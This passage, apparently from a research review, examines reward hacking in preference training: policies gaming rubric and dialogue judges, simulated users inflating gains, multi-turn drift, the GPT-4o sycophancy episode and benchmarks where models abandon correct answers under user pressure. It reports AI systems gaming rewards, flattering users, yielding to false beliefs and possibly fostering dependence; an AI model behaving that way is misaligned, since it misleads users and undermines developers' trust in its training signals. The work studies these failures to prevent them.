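Some developers have replaced the preference score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For the user who has stopped her antidepressants, the criteria might be that the reply acknowledges her feelings, mentions withdrawal symptoms and recommends calling her doctor. Anyone can read the criteria, which is an advantage over a learned score.

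Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave something out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and they counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

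During training, the share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, in similar proportions. The stronger judge therefore greatly reduced this kind of hacking but did not remove it.

The stronger judge did not prevent the policy from improving on the rubric while getting worse overall. Frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's replies were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

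Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is the cause, which is plausible. About 90% of the weight rewarded replies for containing something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead. The counselling rubric above has the same weakness, because a reply could meet all three criteria with a page of standard warnings that drives the user away. The evidence is only a correlation, since the team did not rebalance the rubrics and retrain.

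Adding up the scores for each criterion gives the model another way to exploit the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a reply that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Weighted sums allow the same kind of trade between comfort and truthfulness.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing it at each training step. They removed a random part of each rubric and scored all the replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, then raises the score only when that criterion is kept. They trained on a cheap judge's scores and used a stronger judge to estimate true quality.

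Dropping about half the grading criteria slowed the exploitation of the reward but did not stop it. Without this dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the weaker judge on a set of medical questions rose to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 points on science questions. But it barely changed the best scores during training on the medical questions, and quality still declined after its peak. On science questions, quality fell by 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without.

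Near-duplicate criteria limit the benefit of removing criteria at random. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they removed similar criteria as a group. Upweighting the criteria that best separated good replies from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. They suspect that this concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

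Other researchers repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training begins, whereas *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. This repeats the disagreement over reward models, since the first method assumes that a developer can find the important flaws in advance.

### Judges in dialogue

A judge can also score a reply without a detailed checklist. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge model rewarded it for matching the meaning and information of the person's actual reply.

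The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to the real human lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model could reason before answering. Reasoning seems to have helped it exploit the judge. When two people compared the model's lines with the real ones, the model's lines never won, although the untrained model's had won 36.5% of the time.

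The model learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word, ask unnecessary questions and put several alternative answers in brackets. The researchers added filters and a length-based reward, which stopped some of the simpler tricks but "introduced other hacks". This is a small, informal example of the cycle that Baldo and colleagues tested. However, the same tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the team could not afford to use in training.

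Training the model directly on the real lines avoided the problem. The log-probability rose to −1.72, or −1.24 with reasoning, and people preferred the model's line almost half the time. This approach suits a user simulator, which is meant to imitate people. It is less useful for a counselling assistant, because the model would also copy the recorded counsellors' mistakes, and developers use RLHF partly to improve on imitation.

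Even strong judges can choose the better reply for the wrong reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that write a critique before choosing between two replies. When a judge chose correctly, its critique was still flawed roughly 20–30% of the time. In one example, a judge called both answers to a history question factually correct and chose the better one for its structure, missing errors that a human critic had found in the other. Such a judge could choose the wrong answer once a policy learns to write well-structured answers that contain errors.

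To fix this, the team rewards judges for critiques that resemble human ones. Human critiques are expensive, so another model learns to predict this resemblance. The team has to keep training that model alongside the judge, because its predictions become less accurate as the judge's critiques change.

### What would settle it

Both sides expect some new exploits to appear after another round of repair, so one more round would not settle the disagreement. A better experiment would repeat the cycle at least five times. In each round, researchers would train several policies from the same starting point, have people who hadn't seen the earlier lists look for exploits, and correct the reward model. In a comparison group, the reward model would receive the same number of ordinary preference pairs instead of corrections.

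The results to watch would be the number of new exploits, how common they are, and how far true quality falls from its peak. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run with the reward model alone, quality fell by 0.32 points. If each repair halved that loss, it would be 0.04 points after three repairs, and repairs would be outpacing exploitation. If the loss were still around 0.3 after five repairs, and new exploits appeared after each one, developers would have to plan for continuous monitoring.

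The researchers would also have to measure the harm exploits cause separately from their frequency. A policy that stopped producing ten verbal tics but began encouraging a few users to stop their medication would have fewer exploits but be much more dangerous.

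## Whether training on whole conversations reduces hacking or adds to it

Besides repairing the reward, developers can train the policy on whole conversations, which could reduce reward hacking or increase it. The policy can move further from the replies that raters compared, but the reward model can also detect when the assistant repeats the same trick.

### How drift adds up over turns

The argument that longer conversations make hacking worse starts from Shani and colleagues' result that the KL divergences at each turn add up over a conversation. The user's messages add nothing to the total, because the user would respond to the same dialogue in the same way whichever policy had written it. But the total is averaged over the dialogues that the trained policy reaches, so it grows further if the policy learns to steer users towards subjects on which its replies have changed most.

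Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b · log d), suggests what this could mean for true quality. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.4, and the policy diverges by 4 nats at every turn:

| Turns in the conversation | Total KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.11 |
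| 37 | 148 | 0.01 |

True quality peaks near turn 5 and returns to its starting level near turn 37. These figures are only illustrative, because Gao and colleagues measured the curve on single replies and the values of a, b and the drift per turn are invented.

The weakest assumption is that the policy drifts equally far at every turn, however long the conversation. This would not hold under Shani and colleagues' objective, which is the chance of winning a comparison minus α times the KL divergence of the whole conversation. Moving away from the reference policy can raise the chance of beating it from 50% to 100% at most, so a policy that diverges by more than 0.5/α nats always scores lower than the reference policy. With α = 0.05, the limit is 10 nats in total, which allows an average of 2 nats per turn over five turns but only 0.5 over 20. If the developer instead adds up one score per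 turn and applies the same penalty at each turn, the reward and the penalty both grow with length, and a policy that drifts 4 nats per turn can score higher than the reference policy in a conversation of any length.

Drift in the dialogue history may matter more than the total. A reward model that scores the reply at turn ten also takes the previous nine replies as input. If the policy generated those replies, the dialogue is unlike any that the reward model's raters saw, and the score is more likely to be wrong.

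### When the reward model can see the repetition

The opposing argument is that training on whole conversations can reduce habits that are harmful only when repeated, such as beginning most replies with "Okay". In single-reply training, the policy did not write the assistant's earlier replies, so the reward model may have no repetition to penalise. If the policy continues its own conversations, the reward model's input includes any earlier uses of "Okay", and it can score the next reply that begins that way lower.

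Whether this stops the habit depends on how much lower the score is. Suppose the reward is the average score of four replies, and the first "Okay" adds 0.4 to its reply's score. If each repeat subtracts 0.2, using it in every reply lowers the average by 0.05, while using it once raises the average by 0.1. The policy would learn to say it once, which is harmless. But if each repeat still adds 0.1, using it in every reply raises the average by 0.175, and the policy would learn to do that instead. A reward model is unlikely to learn to penalise repeats unless its raters saw conversations that contained them.

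Baldo and colleagues tested this in their second counselling experiment, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received their average score as its reward. Much as in single-reply training, the score on MindEval, the counselling benchmark, rose at first and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. The reward model failed to prevent hacking even though it could see the policy's earlier replies. When the team added the evolving penalties, the benchmark score stayed high.

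The penalties also indicate what the policy had learned. The language model that reviewed its replies wrote 13 penalties in 195 training steps. Several describe habits from the single-reply run, such as asking several questions at once, offering a menu of answers and recapping what the user had said. A few have no close match in the original single-reply list. These penalise ignoring the user's last message, ending with a ritual question, and praising ordinary remarks as "clever" or "perfect". Flattery can develop without a longer conversation, since a penalty for praising the user's insight also appeared in the single-reply run with the retrained reward model. Longer conversations could still encourage it, because a pleased patient could make later replies easier to score well on.

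None of the 13 penalties mentions fillers such as "Okay", although the single-reply run had needed a penalty for them. This suggests that the reward model may have penalised the repetition, but Baldo and colleagues don't report how often these openings appeared in the multi-turn run.

The experiment shows that hacking still occurs over several turns, but not that it gets worse. Baldo and colleagues plot the two scores without giving numbers for the decline, so readers cannot compare its size with the fall of 0.32 points in the single-reply run. The conversations were also short, with only four replies, less than half the length of the ten-turn conversations in MindEval. And because the reward was an average of scores for individual replies, the test provides little evidence about reward models that score a finished conversation as a whole.

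It was also poorly suited to finding manipulation, because the reviewing model's instructions required every flaw to be "decidable from a single reply alone". A policy that gradually made a patient dependent on its reassurance could pass this check at every turn.

### Two goals and a short look ahead

Baldo and colleagues used a single quality score. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a method they call NeMo to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for both emotional relief and cognitive growth. Cognitive growth means that the user understands her problem better and has a clearer plan for dealing with it.

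Their simulated user has a state for each goal, which changes after every reply. The simulator also estimates which kind of support the user needs most, on the assumption that people are most open to guidance when moderately agitated and less open when very upset or very flat. The weight on cognitive growth therefore rises and then falls as agitation increases, with a different curve for each user, and emotional relief gets the remaining weight. In one example conversation, the weight on cognitive growth rose from 0.20 to 0.76 as the user moved from venting to asking for advice.

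To score a reply, NeMo continues the conversation for a few turns and measures how much each state has changed. If both states improve or both get worse, it combines the changes using the user's current weights. If one improves and the other gets worse, it uses equal weights. Suppose a soothing reply raises emotional relief by 10 but lowers cognitive growth by 6, and the current weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Those weights would give a reward of 6.8. Equal weights reduce it to 2, so the reply still earns a positive reward, but a much smaller one.

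The team tested several versions on 100 simulated users, in conversations of up to ten turns:

| Training | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| None | 58.91 |
| Imitation of selected good replies only | 73.48 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the user's current weights throughout | 72.80 |
| Then reinforcement learning with fixed equal weights | 74.51 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the change over one turn | 75.43 |
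| Then reinforcement learning with the full method, looking two turns ahead | 79.09 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 5.6 points with the full method, but only about one with fixed weights and two when the reward covered a single turn. The full method's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 over three training runs, so these differences are probably not due to chance.

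The results support the view that fixed weights cause trouble when goals compete. Training on emotional relief alone did better than giving both goals equal weight. Weights that follow the user's needs helped only when combined with the special rule for conflicts. Using them throughout was slightly worse than keeping the weights fixed. A plausible reason is that a developer can know what a user needs most without knowing how much harm to the other goal is acceptable.

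Bo and colleagues found that scoring replies by looking two turns ahead worked better than looking one or three turns ahead. They explain that one turn misses delayed effects, while a third adds noise from later replies. With the same number of simulated turns, scoring replies this way also worked better than giving every reply in a conversation the same credit. Both findings fit the diagnosis that noisy credit limits training on long conversations. The team did not track an independent measure of quality as the reward rose, so the findings are not evidence about hacking.

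The same simulator supplied the training rewards and the main test scores, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. The full method's lead over imitation alone shrank from 5.6 points to 1.7 when users' agitation curves differed from those in training, so part of what the policy learned was apparently specific to the users it had practised on. The policy still did better than the untrained model on cognitive growth with two simulators from other teams, scoring 58.5 against 51.2 on one and 48.3 against 38.1 on the other. When the researchers let conversations run to 15 turns, its average score on the original simulator rose to 89.4.

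Four students compared NeMo's conversations with those of RLVER, an earlier method that rewards improvements in a simulated user's emotions. They preferred NeMo on most questions, including how attentive it was and how deeply it connected with the user. But the students were reading the conversations rather than seeking support themselves, and in most of the conversations a language model played the user. RLVER also differs from NeMo in several ways, so the students' preference doesn't show whether the longer view, the changing weights or the imitation stage was responsible.

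### From simulated users to people

An advantage of single-reply training on recorded conversations is that the user's messages can come from real users. Training on live conversations usually uses a simulator to write them instead. The policy can then also learn to exploit any difference between simulated and real users, and longer conversations contain more simulated messages.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested with real people how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, which is the most common approach. Another was the same model after further training on the user's side of real conversations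 with ChatGPT. Two other language models scored each finished conversation, and the score was the reward.

In the test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there:

| Simulated user in training | Score with that simulator, before and after training | Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
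|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

The first assistant gained 20 points in simulation, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. This is reward hacking by the broad definition, although the assistant may not have found a trick. It may just have learned to serve simulated users who are more cooperative and better organised than real ones.

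The disadvantage of role-play training grew with the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues used the more realistic simulator to test two assistants, one trained with that simulator and the other with a role-playing model that began from real opening messages. Both scored lower at later turns, but the second declined much faster. The better assistant's lead also tended to grow over the turns in the study with people, although the estimates for single turns were imprecise.

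Replacing the role-playing model with a more capable one of 32 billion parameters gave no significant improvement on a benchmark of real users' requests, probably because more fluent messages are not necessarily more typical of people. A larger simulator did help when it was trained on real messages. Assistants trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator of this kind beat the untrained assistant in 67.9% of comparisons, and those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one did so in 75.0%.

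These findings seem to conflict with the CollabLLM study, in which Wu and colleagues also trained with a role-playing simulator and found that people were more satisfied. The two teams used different models and rewards, so role-play training evidently can transfer to real users, but developers can't count on it. The study by Suh and colleagues is also limited because both assistants shared one conversation and people chose between single replies. An assistant therefore got little credit for a reply that would have helped three turns later.

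Simulated users can also make a task look easier than it is. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested the same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.5, with different users. It completed 63.6% of tasks with real people, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when one of three leading language models played the customer. Two small models that had not been trained as assistants made the task look harder than it is, lowering the success rate by about 15 points. The researchers then trained their own simulator to behave in 13 ways found in real conversations, such as changing requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user under each of the nine simulators not used in training either group, though that comparison did not include people.

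The difference could be serious for the user who has stopped taking her antidepressants. A cooperative simulator would probably mention the medication at turn three without prompting, but a real user might mention it only if asked. An assistant trained with the simulator would never have needed to ask during training.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that making simulated users less forthcoming is not enough to teach this skill. The researchers hid random sentences in the user's replies from the agent. Hiding about 40% of the sentences lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's score by 12.7 points on a set of customer-service tasks and by 10.9 on a set of booking tasks. Training agents with sentences hidden did not improve their performance under these conditions. When tested with the same share hidden, they scored 39.2% on the customer-service tasks and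 74.8% on the booking tasks, compared with 41.2% and 74.6% for agents trained with complete replies. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask about five times as often, but hardly changed its success.

Assigning credit more precisely did help. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required and what was still missing, then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time when users gave incomplete replies, compared with 72.0% after standard GRPO. So an agent may fail to learn from difficult users because the training algorithm does not identify which of the agent's replies dealt with them well. All the users were simulated, and the sentences missing from their replies were random, whereas real people tend to leave out particular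 things, such as what embarrasses them.

A further difficulty arises when the simulator also provides the reward, as in NeMo, because real users often don't reveal their opinion of a reply. A language model labelled about 239,000 user turns from real ChatGPT conversations, classing 14% as criticism and only 1% as praise. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used these labels to train simulators that write a private judgement of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before they answer.

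The simulators' ratings correlated only modestly with those that people had given to 909 of their own conversations with AI assistants. The correlation was 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing simulators and 0.38 to 0.40 for trained ones. If the relationship were linear, then even at a correlation of 0.40, conversations that a simulator rated two standard deviations above average would be only about 0.8 standard deviations above average in people's ratings. Training against the simulator's ratings could weaken the correlation further, because it would reinforce replies that the simulator rates highly and people do not.

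The trained simulator's ratings worked about as well as an external judge's when used as a training reward. A small assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on a benchmark of real users' requests before training, 41.4% after training on the simulator's ratings, and 41.1% after training on the judge's. Using the simulator's ratings also cut the computation by more than half. But Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with people, and Suh and colleagues found that an assistant can improve a lot in simulation without people noticing any improvement.

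### Separating length from competing goals

Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues show whether long conversations and competing goals worsen each other's effects. Baldo and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept one reward model for overall quality. Bo and colleagues changed the horizon and the treatment of the two goals only one at a time, and relied mainly on a simulator to judge the results.

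An experiment to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of competing objectives would train counselling policies with four rewards: comfort alone, truthfulness alone, safety alone, and a weighted sum of all three. It would use each reward with a horizon of one turn and with a horizon of ten. The reward models, starting policy and amount of computation would stay the same. Every policy would train on ten-turn conversations with the same simulator, so that the horizon changes only how many later scores count towards a reply, not the situations in training. Running each of the eight versions five times would show how much results vary by chance and how often training collapses.

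People would then talk to the policies for ten turns and rate comfort, truthfulness and safety separately. They would need to do this at several stages of training, because a policy that never improved and one that improved and then declined could get the same final score. In Suh and colleagues' study, at least 90 people for each pair of assistants gave a margin of error of about four percentage points. Comparing each of the eight versions with the starting policy at one stage would therefore take about 720 people.

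Suppose that people's ratings of truthfulness, out of 100, fall by 2 points from their peak when the policy trains on truthfulness alone with a one-turn horizon. They fall by 5 points with the same single goal and a ten-turn horizon, and by 6 with three goals and a one-turn horizon. The longer horizon therefore adds 3 points and the extra goals add 4, so if the effects add up, three goals with a ten-turn horizon should produce a fall of 9 points. A fall of 20 would mean that long horizons and competing goals aggravate each other. If the fall were about 2 points in every version, errors in the learned reward would be enough to explain it.

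Ratings at the end of a conversation could still miss manipulation, because a user who has come to depend on the assistant may rate it highly. The researchers should ask the same users again some weeks later, and have clinicians who don't know which policy produced each conversation check for harmful advice.

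## What deployed chatbots show about the cause

Most of the experiments so far used small models and simulated users. Deployed chatbots talk with millions of real people, and their developers train them on several rewards at once, so their failures could show which causes matter in practice. The best-documented case is an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic.

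### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

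OpenAI published a short account within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI already combined several rewards in training, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

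OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its replies haven't improved.

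### Two explanations from OpenAI

In the first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This account supports the view that rewards for single replies favour whatever pleases the user immediately.

In the second account, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This explanation concerns the balance between rewards rather than their timing, and it supports the view that training on a weighted sum of rewards will produce a policy that meets an easier goal instead of a harder one.

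Both explanations may be right, since a thumbs-up is a short-term signal and adding it also weakened the primary reward's influence. To separate them, OpenAI could retrain the model twice from the same starting point. One version would keep the immediate ratings but restore the primary reward's earlier influence. The other would keep the April reward weights but ask users for their ratings a week later. If only the first version stopped being sycophantic, the main problem would be the balance between rewards, and if only the second did, it would be the timing of the ratings. OpenAI has published neither the reward weights nor a test like this. The rollback can't separate the two explanations because it reversed all the changes at once.

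There is less evidence about the other diagnoses. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward may have reflected users' preferences accurately. But without the reward's scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether it also exaggerated those preferences. OpenAI described rating the model's responses to a prompt, and neither account indicates that the model learned to influence users over several turns. OpenAI also did not report any instability in training, and the model had not collapsed, since it passed its capability tests and pleased its users.

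### How users rate harmful conversations

A thumbs-up reward is risky if people approve of conversations that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for such harm. Automated classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

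The team then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted, gave ratings well below average, and many of them expressed regret.

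Delayed feedback would therefore help with some harms more than others. Someone who regrets a message can say so a week later, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be just as grateful as before.

These ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful replies, because users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a safer one. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. In best-of-n sampling, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew.

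So on these prompts, a broader reward neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected it. This fits OpenAI's explanation that another reward had been restraining sycophancy until the thumbs-up signal weakened that reward's influence. However, the two companies' rewards may differ greatly, and the model that judged the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

### Sycophancy over many turns

OpenAI's accounts do not show whether GPT-4o became more sycophantic as conversations went on. Researchers have since measured this in other models by having a user repeatedly disagree with the model.

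Even one or two extra turns can change a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) studied scaffolding, the feedback and review steps that agents go through. Six older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15.5–34% when the user claimed the opposite of their answer.

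On average, the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of cases and a wrong one in about 6%, while accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the changed answers should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points instead of about six. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although accuracy fell for all six models.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position against another copy through ten rounds of rebuttal. The defender became more likely to switch sides as the debate went on (log-odds coefficient 0.50). If that is the effect of one round, each round multiplied the odds of a switch by about 1.65. The odds were also about 2.4 times as high when rebuttals drew on the attacker's invented personal experience as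 when they were generic (coefficient 0.87). But the positions were debatable and the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider, so some switches may have been reasonable.

The longest test is Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, with up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a mistaken user who never gave in and wrote a new argument in response to each reply. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, and half assumed that a stereotype was true. Sonnet 5 also judged when a model had collapsed, meaning that it stated the user's false belief as a general truth. The results for the four commercial models were:

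| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would clearly miss many failures. But these totals are cumulative, so they never fall, and they would rise even if the model were no more likely to give in at later turns. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn would collapse in 23% of conversations by turn five and 72% by turn 25.

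GPT-5.6 Terra's results on false facts look much like this. It held firm through turn five in 75 conversations, then gave in during the next five turns in 20 of them (27%). That rate fell to between 11% and 17% of the remaining conversations in each of the three later blocks of five turns. Its resistance may still have weakened, since the remaining questions were probably those it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro did get worse at first. It held firm through turn five in 49 conversations, but gave in before turn ten in 42 of them.

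More turns do not always increase sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, reports that pressure over several turns made their reasoning less sycophantic on all but one dataset. Sycophancy also varies between products. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, but results differed greatly between the chat and developer interfaces. Automated tests may therefore misjudge what ordinary users experience.

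### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem with safety. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI gave no measurements of how often this happens or after how many turns.

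In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that unwanted responses had fallen by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, the company also said the new model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI would need to publish the same figure for equally difficult short conversations to show whether length still affects reliability.

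Anthropic compares new models with their predecessors in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with them. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety in single replies and in conversations can evidently change separately, so developers need to test both. But these comparisons don't show how a model's behaviour changes between the first turn and the last.

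### Other reasons for drift

When a model drifts during a long conversation, its parameters normally stay the same, but its input comes to include more text, more information about the user, more of the user's arguments and more of its own replies. Each of these could cause drift in a model that never had preference training, so drift alone doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit its reward.

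The user's messages matter. Tang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 50% of conversations when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but in 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Across models, emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0–25.6% for other tactics.

Information about the user can also affect a chatbot's replies without a long exchange. In single-turn tests on Qwen3 235B, Kelley and Riedl added a description of the user to a message that disagreed with the model. When the description gave only demographic details, a judge found the reply more open to the user's view than a reply without the description in 83.5% of comparisons. Neutral text had no effect (50.0%), so the extra length was not responsible. A chatbot's memory could have a similar effect, because it also supplies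 details about the user. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

The role of length itself is less clear. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a study by Jain and colleagues, which found that interaction context can increase sycophancy whatever its content. But models don't seem to give in simply because they lose track of the facts. Tang and colleagues found that the written reasoning of four models still contained the correct position in 50–89% of cases when they gave in, depending on the model and the type of question. That looks like sycophancy, but a model could have learned to yield this way from human dialogue in its pretraining data rather than from RLHF.

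Developers can also change behaviour without retraining. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-relevant context, which improved its rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for possible harm to others. These fixes don't identify the cause, since instructions can suppress a habit wherever the model learned it.

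### Comparing models before and after preference training

A better test compares the same model before and after preference training. Two teams did this with open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and finally preference training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A more confident model changes its answer less under the same influence from the user, so the team compared questions on which the models had been equally confident. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed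 its answers more often, including those with only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made such changes less frequent in the Tülu 3 models but more frequent in OLMo 2.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and measured how often models gave up a correct answer:

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
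|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Here the pretrained models gave in most often, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found. The tests may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' user only expressed doubt. Yang and colleagues' pretrained models also produced more malformed answers than later versions did. But both teams found that preference training sometimes reduces sycophancy. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, under which training can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on which replies score highest.

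Across three benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose more, by 11.7 points, in a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule it out as a cause. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so the new models may have learned sycophancy from that data. The preferred replies in the preference data also showed more signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones, on average, in all three model families. GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update to the deployed model, so a change in rewards may still do harm after the earlier training stages are complete.

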